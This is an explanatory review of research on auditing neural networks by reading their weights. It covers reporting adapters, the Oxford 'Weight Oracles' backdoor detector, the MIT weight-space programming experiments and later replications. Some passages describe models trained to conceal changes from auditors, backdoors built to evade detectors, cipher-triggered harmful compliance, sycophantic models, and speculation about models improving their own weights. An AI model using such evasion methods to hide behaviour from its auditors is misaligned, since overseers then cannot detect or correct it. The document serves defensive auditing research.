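
Most of these experiments use models with one deliberate change, but real fine-tuning changes many things. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a model with 52 related behaviours that all exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers. The adapter reported 16 of the behaviours, while questioning the model without it revealed 2. It never reported the goal behind them, getting high scores, so an auditor would still have had to work out what connected them. The adapter had been trained only on models with one behaviour to report. Averaged models might help with this, but the three main benchmarks in *WaXup* test models with one task or behaviour each.

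An outside reader has a similar limit. *LoRAcles* acknowledges that its readers invent things and currently report only the most prominent changes. A reader that keeps only the 16 strongest directions could also discard a weak but important change if the model has many stronger ones.

Training a model to conceal a change should affect the two designs differently. When the changed model reports on itself, that training is active while it answers, and the reporting adapter has to overcome it. AuditBench shows that it often can, but the models tested had learned only to resist questions. Someone who knew that auditors would use a reporting adapter could train a model to resist that too. An outside reader never runs the changed weights, so a learned denial can't directly suppress the reader's answer. But learning the denial also changes the weights, and the reader could describe the denial and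 miss what it hides.

A report can also describe only part of a change. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher and behave normally otherwise. For seven of the nine, the reports produced with the reporting adapter said that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but they did not mention the cipher. An auditor who then tested the model with unencrypted harmful requests would have seen it refuse them, and might have dismissed a correct report as a false alarm.

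Neither design is well suited to describing behaviour that the model had before fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours from AuditBench. The adapter reported them 22 and 26 per cent of the time when they were added after it was trained, but only 8 and 10 per cent of the time when they were already in the original model. A reader that receives only the weight difference would get no information about such behaviour, because subtracting the original weights removes everything the two models have in common.

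## October 2026: a language model trained to read raw weights

Reading a network's full weights avoids this gap and doesn't require an original version for comparison. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained a language model to read the weights of very small transformers. They first tested whether the model could work out a network's outputs from its weights, then trained it to answer questions about what might be wrong with a network.

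### Weight rows as tokens

The reader is Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. Each target is a one-layer transformer that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and picks one of ten classes. The researchers trained every target on a random assignment of tokens to classes, so the reader could not predict a target's behaviour by recognising a familiar task.

Every row of a weight matrix becomes one token. A row contains 8 or 16 numbers, but Qwen represents each token with 2,048, so a linear layer P, trained along with the reader, converts one into the other. The researchers then add a vector t that marks which matrix the row came from:

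token = P × row + t

For example, suppose Qwen used only three numbers per token, and P kept both numbers of a two-number row and appended their sum. The row (2, −1) would become (2, −1, 1). If t for that matrix were (0, 0, 5), adding it would give the token (2, −1, 6). The matrix sizes listed in the paper add up to 66 rows, so a whole target takes about as much of the prompt as a couple of sentences.

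The reader can distinguish a row of weights from a list of activations only by the marks. When the researchers left out the marks, the reader could not learn even the simplest exercise.

In the simulation phase, the reader received a different target at every training step. If the targets had repeated, it could have memorised their outputs without learning to use the weights. The researchers also varied the targets' training time and settings so that the weights differed in size and structure.

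### Simulating the target

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying a matrix by a list of activations, which takes one dot product per row. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) and activations (2, 1), the dot products are 2 + 2 = 4 and 6 − 1 = 5. In the first exercise, the reader received a random matrix with ten rows and had to identify the row that gave the largest dot product. Its accuracy stayed at chance, about 10 per cent, for some 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92 per cent around step 2,200.

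Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". Kabra and colleagues cite one explanation, in which the network slowly builds a general method alongside a cruder one, and the pressure to keep weights small eventually favours the general method. The jump was sensitive to the training settings and didn't happen when the researchers cut the learning rate by two-thirds.

They then asked for a longer calculation in a single forward pass of the reader. It had to simulate the part of the target that processes each position separately:

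output = h + W2 · GELU(W1 · h)

Here h is the list of activations, W1 and W2 are weight matrices, and GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. The reader's accuracy stopped at 45 per cent. A classifier given only h and no weights scored 45.1 per cent. The formula adds h to the weights' contribution, so the output often resembles h. If h is (5, 1) and the weights contribute (−1, 2), the output is (4, 3), and "about the same as h" is a reasonable guess. The reader had apparently learned this shortcut instead of using the matrices.

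The solution was to split each forward pass of the target into five passes by the reader, each of which multiplies activations by one weight matrix. Between passes, ordinary code applies GELU, adds the biases and h, and does the remaining steps, including one of the matrix multiplications in the attention layer. After training on random matrices, the reader scored 88 to 93 per cent on trained targets from the start, and with further training it reached 99.0 per cent on targets it had not seen.

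The model succeeded at arithmetic more than at interpretation, because the code contains the structure of the calculation and the people who wrote it knew how the target was built. Kabra and colleagues accept that nobody needs a language model to multiply a matrix by a vector. They wanted to know whether a language model could learn to use weights supplied as tokens at all, and they found that it could.

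### Is composition the limit?

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the reader has access to the weights but cannot combine several operations in one pass. There are theoretical reasons to expect such a limit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes its next token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that intermediate tokens remove this restriction because each one carries results into a new forward pass. On problems that get harder as the input gets longer, small transformers that wrote intermediate tokens were always right, while those that answered directly failed once the input was too long for their depth. The five passes with code in between similarly carry results from one pass to the next.

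But this limit can't explain the plateau at 45 per cent. Qwen 2.5 3B has 36 layers, and the task required only two matrix multiplications with one simple function between them. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for a transformer with under 2 billion weights that can do much more in a single forward pass. It can run a 125-million-weight transformer and even approximately fine-tune it. It receives the smaller model's weights in extra tokens at the start of its input, much as the Oxford reader does, and calculates dot products through attention.

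Panigrahi and colleagues designed their transformer's weights, whereas the Oxford reader had to learn a method through training. The plateau therefore shows what one training procedure failed to find. That procedure fails to learn even dot products at a lower learning rate, so it could well miss other things. A better test would require only the part that the weights contribute, excluding h, so that the reader would get no credit for copying h. Still, a reader trained to answer in one step may learn a shortcut that ignores most of the weights, and you can't tell this from its accuracy alone.

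### Earlier backdoor detectors

An auditor rarely needs an exact simulation of the target, since running the target is easier. Kabra and colleagues therefore turned to whether the target contains a backdoor, which running it may not reveal. Researchers had already built several detectors that look for backdoors by examining only the weights.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The detector gives every network a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Medical researchers use the same measure for tests that separate sick people from healthy ones, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. If three backdoored networks score 9, 6 and 2, and three clean ones score 5, 3 and 1, the backdoored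 network scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear classifier that detects backdoored networks using up to 1,000 of their individual weights. On five of six sets of networks from a US government competition, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. The average size of the weights was no better than chance in a typical case, although one might expect a backdoored network to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger.

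The classifier compares the weight at the same position across many networks, so it can fail because of permutation symmetry. When networks had started from different random weights, Huster and colleagues sorted the values in each matrix by size before comparing them. This raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of digit classifiers. For networks fine-tuned from a common original, whose units already matched, sorting discarded useful information and usually made the results slightly worse.

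On the sixth set, where the test networks and their triggers differed from those in training, the AUROC was only 0.52. Other trained detectors also do best on attacks like those in their training data. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco et al. trained a network on the weights of about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. It was over 99 per cent accurate on triggers like those in its training set, but had only "some success" on others.

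Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested this weakness on adapters for Llama-2-7B. For each attention head, their detector, Z-PEFT, summarises the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its separate directions. They trained it on three kinds of attack and tested it on a fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test attack, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.94. Of two older detectors, one that reads the raw adapter weights had 0.84, and a simpler one that uses singular values from a single layer had 0.47. But Z-PEFT fell to 0.26 on one unfamiliar type of adapter, so it usually ranked clean adapters of that type as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

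### Training on harmless defects

All these detectors learned from examples of backdoors, but an auditor may not have any examples of the attack that matters. Kabra and colleagues therefore trained their reader without backdoors. They made ten kinds of targets, one of them healthy. Some of the others had dead hidden units, random noise in their weights, or no training at all. About a third had changes to the attention layer's value and output matrices, which determine what information moves from one position to another. For instance, the researchers enlarged these matrices or strengthened a single direction in them.

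Strengthening a direction raises its singular value. In a typical healthy target, the strongest direction of the value matrix has a singular value of 0.8, about 27 per cent of the sum of all the singular values. Raising it to 2.1 and leaving the others alone increases its share to about 49 per cent. A backdoor can change the singular values in a similar way if the target has to carry a strong signal from the trigger to the position where it predicts a class.

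The reader learned to answer 17 fixed questions by choosing from a short list of answers. The questions included whether a model has dead neurons and whether its weights suggest a shortcut for a particular input. The researchers trained the reader on a pool of 60 targets that they kept replacing, about 4,400 in all. To look for backdoors, they combined its answers to 13 of the questions into one score, which was higher when the reader favoured suspicious answers more strongly. A typical clean target scored −55.5, and one clearly backdoored target scored 93.5. The backdoored target that was hardest to detect scored −56.5, because its backdoor had hardly changed the weights.

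One of the defects makes the claim that the reader detects unfamiliar attacks less impressive. To create it, the researchers trained the target on its normal task and also to choose a particular class whenever a particular token appeared, in any position. They call this a harmless shortcut and acknowledge that it is the closest training example to a backdoor. The two are very similar, because the standard backdoor in their tests also makes one token produce one class, but only when the token comes first.

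### Results by attack

On the standard backdoor, the oracle had an average AUROC of 0.93 over five runs. On an equal mixture of four attacks, its AUROC was 0.81. The mixture consists of the standard backdoor and three variants. One variant has its trigger in the last position, so the signal can largely bypass the value and output matrices. In the "stealth" attack, the backdoor had one-fiftieth of its usual influence on training, which leaves a fainter mark but means the trigger typically works only 40 to 90 per cent of the time. In the "adversarial" attack, training penalised the target for looking unusual on the statistics that simple detectors measure.

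The table compares the oracle with two of these simple detectors. One measures the total size of the weights. The other combines the strength of the value and output matrices with the concentration of their singular values. The last column is for an oracle that began training from the simulator.

| AUROC by attack | Total size of weights | Value and output statistics | Oracle | Oracle started from the simulator |
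|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.974 |
| Adversarial | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 | 0.566 |
| Stealth | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 | 0.496 |

The statistics on the value and output matrices work well when the attack strongly affects those matrices, but are no better than chance on the other two attacks. The oracle is clearly better on those two and slightly worse on the standard attack, but it does reasonably well on all four. An auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect should prefer it, as Kabra and colleagues argue.

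The evidence for this is fairly thin. The test set for the main result had 50 backdoored targets. If the mixed set was the same size, each row of the table is based on about a dozen targets, so a difference such as 0.82 against 0.80 means little. The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.752 for its best value and output detector when discussing the standard attack, and does not explain why this differs from the 0.927 in its comparison. The oracle clearly beats the detector on this attack if the lower figure is right, but not if the higher one is.

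The rival detectors are also a weak comparison, since both are fixed formulas. A small network trained on the same harmless defects would be a better one, and Kabra and colleagues list this as an open question. In their analysis, a simple classifier applied to the reader's early layers already had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 at the end, so such a network might do well. Pitzalis and colleagues also show that a detector based on well-chosen statistics can detect many unfamiliar attacks, at least when it has been trained on other backdoors. It is therefore unclear how much the language model adds to detection, beyond letting the auditor ask questions in English.

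Starting the oracle's training from the simulator reduced the AUROC on the mixed set from 0.81 to 0.73. It helped with the standard attack but made the oracle useless against the stealth attack. Kabra and colleagues explain that the simulator had learned to calculate dot products, while most of the diagnostic questions concern the size and pattern of the weights. The simulator did help with questions about the strength of the path through the value and output matrices. Its 99.0 per cent accuracy in simulation is therefore little evidence for the diagnoses, and the best oracle on the mixed set was never trained to simulate.

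### False alarms

An AUROC doesn't show how many alarms an auditor would have to investigate. At one setting, the oracle detected 94 per cent of standard backdoors and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean targets. Suppose that an auditor checks 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors:

true alarms = 0.94 × 10 ≈ 9

false alarms = 0.20 × 990 = 198

Only about one alarm in 22 would be real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the oracle could flag at most about 1 per cent of clean models.

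The oracle could still be useful for deciding which models to examine first. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the models it did not flag would have a backdoor, compared with one in 100 before screening. But these figures are for the standard attack, and the oracle would miss more backdoors of the other kinds at the same false-alarm rate.

### Size, and what the oracle detects

The paper puts its targets at about 2,000 parameters, although the matrix sizes it lists account for only about 600. Either way, they are millions of times smaller than the language models that people worry about. Larger targets need more tokens, and even with 4,096 weights per token, most of Llama-3.1-8B would not fit in its own context window. Qwen also represents each token with 2,048 numbers, which is plenty for the small targets' rows of 8 weights, but a linear layer cannot compress a row of 4,096 weights into 2,048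 numbers without losing information.

Kabra and colleagues expect the direct method to become impractical beyond a few million weights. They suggest compressing the weights first, but have not tested whether the signs of a backdoor would survive compression. *LoRAcles* reports readers for models with 14 and 70 billion weights, but these read adapters rather than full weights.

Besides size, another obstacle is that the oracle, according to Kabra and colleagues, detects statistical correlates of backdoors rather than the mechanism. It learned that backdoors tend to go with unusually strong value and output matrices, and it does worst when the signal takes another path. A harmless model with an unusually strong attention path could look just as suspicious. The oracle could not identify a trigger even in principle, because it was not given the table that converts the target's tokens into activations.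 The "adversarial" targets had been trained to evade simple statistics, but not the oracle itself.

Finding the hidden input is much harder than noticing that something is odd. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small networks trained to recognise 16 secret strings of zeros and ones. The researchers trained a reader to name the strings from the weights, which it received as one token per unit, each marked with its layer. For networks with one hidden layer, the reader's 16 best guesses included about 7 of the 16 strings, while a search that started from the weights of single units found nearly all of them. For larger networks with three hidden layers and longer strings, the reader found 1.8 strings on average and the search found 1.7. In another group of three-layer networks, both found almost none.

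The researchers had not tried to hide these strings. They had only trained the networks to reject near misses as well as random strings, and this alone defeated most search methods once a network had more than one hidden layer. The Oxford targets have a single layer, so success on them is weak evidence about deeper networks. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) planted three triggers, and a general-purpose model that read weights as text also struggled, finding one of them.

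A 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues partly motivated *Weight Oracles*. They used cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient search over inputs can trigger. The oracle has not been tried on these backdoors, and its test attacks all use a single token to trigger a single class. Kabra and colleagues think detecting cryptographic backdoors would require an oracle that carries out parts of the target's computation step by step as it reads.

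## November 2026: a general-purpose model is given weights as text

The Oxford reader needed a special input layer and training on thousands of small networks to make diagnoses. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, an off-the-shelf model OpenAI had released in September, could read weights printed as ordinary text. The four researchers, all at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, use "weight-space programming" to mean that a general-purpose language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, guided by a description in words and without gradient training.

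Their blog post describes eight experiments. In four, Astra had to work out something about a network, in two it had to repair one, and in two it had to write one from scratch. The researchers also published logs of every prompt, every reply and all the code Astra ran. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) used this material to separate results measured over thousands of trials from those that rest on three or four correct answers. Most of the results on reading networks are in the second group.

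### Weights as text

In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. They pasted one network's weights into a prompt as decimal numbers, such as −0.180 and 0.191, and asked the model which game the network had learned. Willison (2026) quotes the prompt in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. The model had to answer in a single response, without using code or a calculator. Willison checked that the prompts for the four games differ only in the weights.

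Each game network receives five numbers for each of the grid's 100 cells, or 500 inputs in total. One shows whether the cell contains the agent (the piece that the network controls), and the others cover moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units each and one output for each of five moves.

| Part of the network | Weights | Biases | Total |
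|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 500 × 32 | 32 | 16,032 |
| First to second hidden layer | 32 × 32 | 32 | 1,056 |
| Second hidden layer to moves | 32 × 5 | 5 | 165 |
| Whole network | | | 17,253 |

About 93 per cent of the numbers therefore belong to the first layer. The prompt tells Astra what each of the five kinds of input represents, which matters a lot.

Text is an expensive way to supply weights, because a language model splits a decimal number into several tokens. A network with 13,586 weights takes about 36,000 to 63,000 tokens, depending on how the numbers are written, or roughly 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight. At that rate, a game network takes about 46,000 to 80,000 tokens. The largest target in the post, a language model called Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 0.8 billion weights, so even the compact format would need

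0.8 billion × 36,000 ÷ 13,586 ≈ 2.1 billion tokens

This is about 16,000 times as much text as Llama-3.1-8B can take in at once. A row of 8 weights would take 21 to 37 tokens as text, compared with a single token for the Oxford reader.

Nobody can paste a useful language model into a prompt, so Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a Python session in all three experiments on language models. There it could calculate with the weights and look only at the results. For Qwen, it could also run the target model. Astra also had Python when it wrote a network to play Go, but it had no tools when it named the games, repaired a car controller or wrote networks for three smaller games.

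*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing software spaCy, called the post misleading for describing such different arrangements as "natively" reading weights. The objection is fair. A model that multiplies matrices in Python and interprets the result is doing what human interpretability researchers do, which is different from taking in 17,253 numbers and answering without running any code, a task people would find very tedious.

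### Games and shapes

Astra named all four games correctly, and was 99 per cent confident about Breakout. Only the weights changed from one prompt to the next, so it can't have succeeded by always guessing the most famous game. It can't have memorised the networks either, because the researchers had trained them for the experiment.

But the task is easier than it sounds. Takehi and colleagues explain that the agent's strongest weights in the Breakout network lie along the bottom row of the grid, which suggests a paddle, and a paddle there suggests Breakout. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that a few lines of code make the same pattern visible to anyone. For each input, his code takes the 32 weights that leave it and calculates their overall size:

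size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

If there were three hidden units instead of 32, an input with weights (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) would have a size of √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3, and one with weights (0.03, −0.04, 0) would have a size of 0.05. Goedecke coloured each cell of the grid by this size and made a separate map for each kind of input.

The maps look like the games because training changes only the weights that affect the output. If an input is always zero, its weights have no effect, so they keep their small starting values. The agent in Breakout never leaves the bottom row, so only the weights from that row grow. In Pac-Man, the map shows the corridors of the maze. Goedecke thinks a person who saw the maps without labels would recognise at least three of the four games.

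Astra had to estimate these sizes without a calculator, which is impressive in its way, but the first layer mostly shows where things appear on the board. The network's response to them also depends on the other 1,221 numbers, and Astra may not need to read those to name the game. Goworek and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried Astra on new games.

The second experiment has the same weakness. It used three small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. One drew circles, one squares and one triangles, and Astra named the right shape each time. In these models the last layer connects hidden units directly to pixels, so its weights resemble pictures of the shape. Maier points out that Astra drew the shapes as outlines, although the models produce filled shapes. It had apparently recognised the shape without working out exactly what the network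 draws.

### Small language models

In the third experiment, the researchers took away this kind of help. The targets were three small transformers, each trained on a different language to predict text one character at a time. The researchers removed each transformer's input and output layers, which connect the rest of the network to particular characters, much as the labelled grid connects a game network to the board.

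Astra still named the right language in all six attempts. Random guessing among three languages would get all six right about once in 729 times, although the attempts covered only three models and so may not be independent. Astra's stated confidence was modest, between 0.48 and 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a random guess.

A stronger result from this experiment concerns copying heads. These are attention heads that look back at an earlier character and make the model more likely to write it again. One way to find them is to multiply a head's value and output matrices. If the product is

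(2, 0)
(0, 2)

then the head turns the activations (1, 3) into (2, 6). This is the same pattern made stronger, so the head copies what it reads. If the rows of the product are (0, 2) and (−2, 0), the result is (6, −2), which is a different pattern.

Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the copying heads in each model, and its answers exactly matched what the researchers had measured by running the models. This is better evidence than correctly naming a game, because the answer is part of the network's mechanism, it isn't visible in the layout of the inputs, and the researchers could check it against an independent measurement. Elhage and colleagues had published the method years earlier, though Takehi and colleagues note that they never mentioned it to Astra.

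The seventh experiment is the closest to an audit. Astra received two language models, one of them sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users whether or not they were right. In four attempts, Astra never identified the sycophantic model from the weights alone. The researchers then let Astra choose texts and see the models' attention patterns on them, which show how much each position drew on each earlier one. Astra then picked the sycophantic model in three out of three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

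Attention patterns are activations, so Astra succeeded only when it could observe the models processing text. It also had to know which texts might reveal sycophancy, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which texts to try.

### Two repairs

In the fourth experiment, Astra had to repair the target network. A successful repair has to change what the network does, whereas a reader can give the right name for the wrong reason. The target controlled a simulated car that had to jump over a strip on the ground. The car first had to back up to get enough speed for the ramp, and the trained network never managed this in 256 attempts. Astra edited 3.5 per cent of the weights in one go, without tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

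Astra received no feedback on its edit, so it can't have found the edit by trial and error. It must have worked out something about how the weights control the car, but it's hard to tell how much from one edit to one network. A stronger tendency to reverse near the ramp may have been enough, and Astra could have added that without understanding the rest.

The repair that attracted the most attention was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck repeating itself, and its documentation includes a warning about this. In an initial test, 85 of 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra could use Python on the weights and run the model a limited number of times on some practice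 problems.

Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the activations, which hidden units in layers 15 and 19 were strengthening, and subtracted it from some of their weights. Suppose that w is the list of weights through which a unit adds to the next activations, and d is an unwanted direction of length 1. The standard way to remove d is

new w = w − (w · d) d

If w is (3, 4) and d is (0, 1), then w · d is 4 and the new weights are (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). The unit can no longer move the activations in the unwanted direction, but its other effects remain. Astra made an edit of this general kind, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

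The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The researchers ran Astra once for each number of forward passes.

| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| 10 | – | 49.0% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 62.3% |

On GSM8K, a collection of easier word problems, the score with 50 passes rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent.

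Qwen's MATH-500 score rose sixfold, but the researchers say that Astra's edit didn't teach it mathematics. Qwen simply finished more of its answers. The share that hit the token limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent, so the share that it finished rose from about 7 to 67 per cent. Before the edit, correct answers were about as common as finished ones, which suggests that Qwen usually got a problem right if it reached the end. After the edit, at most 72 per cent of the finished answers were right (48.1 ÷ 66.9). The finished answers were no more accurate than before, although the few problems that Qwen originally finished were probably easy ones.

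Takehi and colleagues tested this explanation on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller language model from Google that rarely gets into loops. If Astra could add mathematical ability by editing weights, its edits should have helped this model too, but the model's score on MATH-500 went from 6.8 per cent to 7.7 per cent at best.

An engineer at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, rebuilt the edited Qwen model from the logs and re-ran its evaluation. The Qwen result is useful, but it is weaker evidence that Astra understands weights than the car is. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Astra had plenty of opportunity to search, since the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк, and Astra could test its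 ideas on the running model. The scores also don't rise steadily with the number of passes. On IFEval, the 25-pass edit did worse than the 10-pass edit, and with a single run for each, there is no way to tell how much of the difference is luck.

The post also lacks a comparison with simpler remedies. Changing the settings that control how the model picks its next word might stop many of the loops, and Goworek and colleagues cite a finding that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. Interpretability researchers also have established tools for finding and removing a direction, which might have found this one faster.

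### Networks written from scratch

In the remaining two experiments, Astra had no trained weights to interpret. For three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, it received the rules and wrote a complete network in one reply, without tools or a chance to test it. The researchers compared its networks with networks of the same design that they had trained with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes moves more likely if they led to higher rewards.

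| Game | Average score, Astra's network | Average score, PPO after 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

The summary at the top of the post compares Astra with PPO after only 100 million steps. Against PPO with the longer training, Astra won clearly at Breakout, nearly drew at Asterix and lost at Seaquest. The Breakout win is also less impressive than it looks, because PPO can score much higher than 25. Goworek and colleagues cite a tuned version that reached 679, though it may have been scored differently.

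The structure of Astra's Breakout network shows that Astra designed a short program and translated it into weights, as Tracr does. The first layer computes where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the first layer uses just 6 of its 32 units. Many weights in the second layer are in the hundreds, so its units are either fully on or fully off.

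Astra used Python to write a network of 1.5 million weights that plays Go on a 9-by-9 board. The network used ideas that any Go player knows, such as counting the empty points around a group of stones and noticing when a group is one move from capture. The version Astra wrote without running the network won 54 to 55 per cent of 2,000 games against each of two small PPO networks. When Astra could use 50 forward passes to improve the network, it won 81 to 84 per cent. Against a PPO network of the same size, trained on 20.5 million games, Astra's network won 26 to 43 per cent of games without the passes and 70 to 79 per cent with them.

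These measurements are solid. To write such networks, Astra must be able to predict what a given set of weights will compute, which is part of reading them. But Astra chose the computation and laid it out tidily, so its success may not carry over to trained weights, as with Tracr's networks. Maier also notes that the researchers didn't test the same strategies as ordinary programs, so it isn't clear whether turning them into networks has any benefit.

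### Reactions

The post spread quickly. Takehi and colleagues had described Astra's abilities as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms", and had predicted that language models would soon optimise network weights by reasoning about them. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, some observers thought that a future model might improve its own weights, then use its greater ability to improve them again. Others hoped that models could inspect new AI systems and catch misbehaviour early. The article adds that the target networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

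The experiments offer little support for the first idea. Astra removed a fault from Qwen but could not improve Gemma, which didn't have that fault. Goworek and colleagues also suspect that running a frontier model long enough to build a network might cost more than training it the usual way, at least for networks this small.

Several researchers questioned the comparison with humans. Goedecke thinks a good machine-learning researcher could have done everything in the post. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called it a cool paper but thought it showed Astra doing "old school" interpretability research rather than "anything spooky". Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who was not involved in the work, told the Hindustan Times that the abilities had probably emerged only because Astra had been trained on earlier experiments of the same kind that people had done.

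The copying heads fit Barez's explanation well, since Astra used a published method without being told about it. If he is right, Astra should do best where human researchers already have a technique that works, and they mostly lack such techniques for large language models. A model that applied the known techniques competently would still be valuable, because people have never had time to apply them to every part of a large network, and the model could cover far more of it. If a comprehensive understanding of frontier models ever comes, Barez said, "It'll be the happiest day of my life," but it is still a long way off.

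Takehi and colleagues list "auditing without evaluation" as the first possible use of their approach. They imagine a model that finds hidden problems or capabilities in a network before anyone has run it. None of the eight experiments included a backdoor or other deliberately hidden behaviour.

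## November 2026: replications and controls

Over the following weeks, other researchers repeated most of the MIT experiments, often with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra and with more attempts at each question. They reproduced many of the results. The new studies also used more controls to test whether right answers came from the weights.

### What each control rules out

A prompt that contains a network's weights also shows how many inputs and outputs the network has, which may be enough for a good guess at its task. The simplest control is an untrained network with the same layout. It has learned nothing, so a reader that names a task for it must be guessing. But random starting weights are easy to recognise, so a reader can pass this control and still guess from the layout whenever a network looks trained.

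Shuffling the weights within each matrix is a stricter control, and works like Atkinson's test with scrambled neurons. If the model reading the weights gives the same answer with the same confidence after the shuffle, it was not using their arrangement.

Because of permutation symmetry, reordering the hidden units shouldn't change the reader's answer, but this barely tests a reader that goes through the weights line by line. In the six-weight network, the weights leaving x1 are (1, −1), or (−1, 1) if the two hidden units swap places. Their norm is √2 in either order, so a reader that ranks the inputs by the norm of their weights gets the same ranking.

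The last control reorders the output labels. A classifier's outputs are numbered, not named, and public datasets number their classes in a fixed order that a language model may have memorized. The reordered network is as accurate as before, but a reader that relies on the memorized order will misname the classes.

### A correct split with the wrong names

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed of BRAC University in Dhaka gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools. Each network had about 125,000 weights. Two had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, and Claude identified the dataset both times, with 90 and 92 per cent confidence. It relied partly on the last layer, where several hidden units push the outputs for vehicles (0, 1, 8 and 9 in CIFAR-10's usual numbering)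 and animals (2 to 7) in opposite directions. Ahmed confirmed this pattern in the weights.

Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the split in its new position but concluded that the groups matched the standard order.

| Output | What it recognised | Name in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
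| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Claude interpreted nine pairs of classes in this network and got all nine wrong. To see how this can happen, suppose a hidden unit adds 0.3 to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 and subtracts 0.2 from the others. The four classes must have something in common, but the numbers would be the same whether it was wheels or legs. To find out which, Claude would have had to trace the unit back through the earlier layers to the pixels. Claude said in its replies that it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. It acknowledged the ambiguity on one of the unaltered networks, writing, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

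The calculations themselves were often good. Some of Ahmed's networks had stopped training after only three updates, and Claude worked this out from a quantity called the running variance. It starts at 1, and each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value and adds 10 per cent of a new measurement. If the measurements are small, three updates leave about

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Claude found values near this and inferred about three updates.

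It used a similar argument on networks that recognised handwritten Japanese characters. The prompt described the input as a colour image, but Ahmed had copied a grey one into the red, green and blue channels. Identical channels receive identical updates, so the difference between a filter's red weight and its green weight never changes from its random starting value. Each filter has 27 inputs, and the software draws starting weights between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so no difference can exceed

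2 ÷ √27 ≈ 0.385

Claude found no larger difference and correctly concluded that the images were greyscale. The evidence was weaker than Claude had judged, because two networks trained on colour photographs also stayed below the limit. Claude then named MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 80 and 85 per cent confidence.

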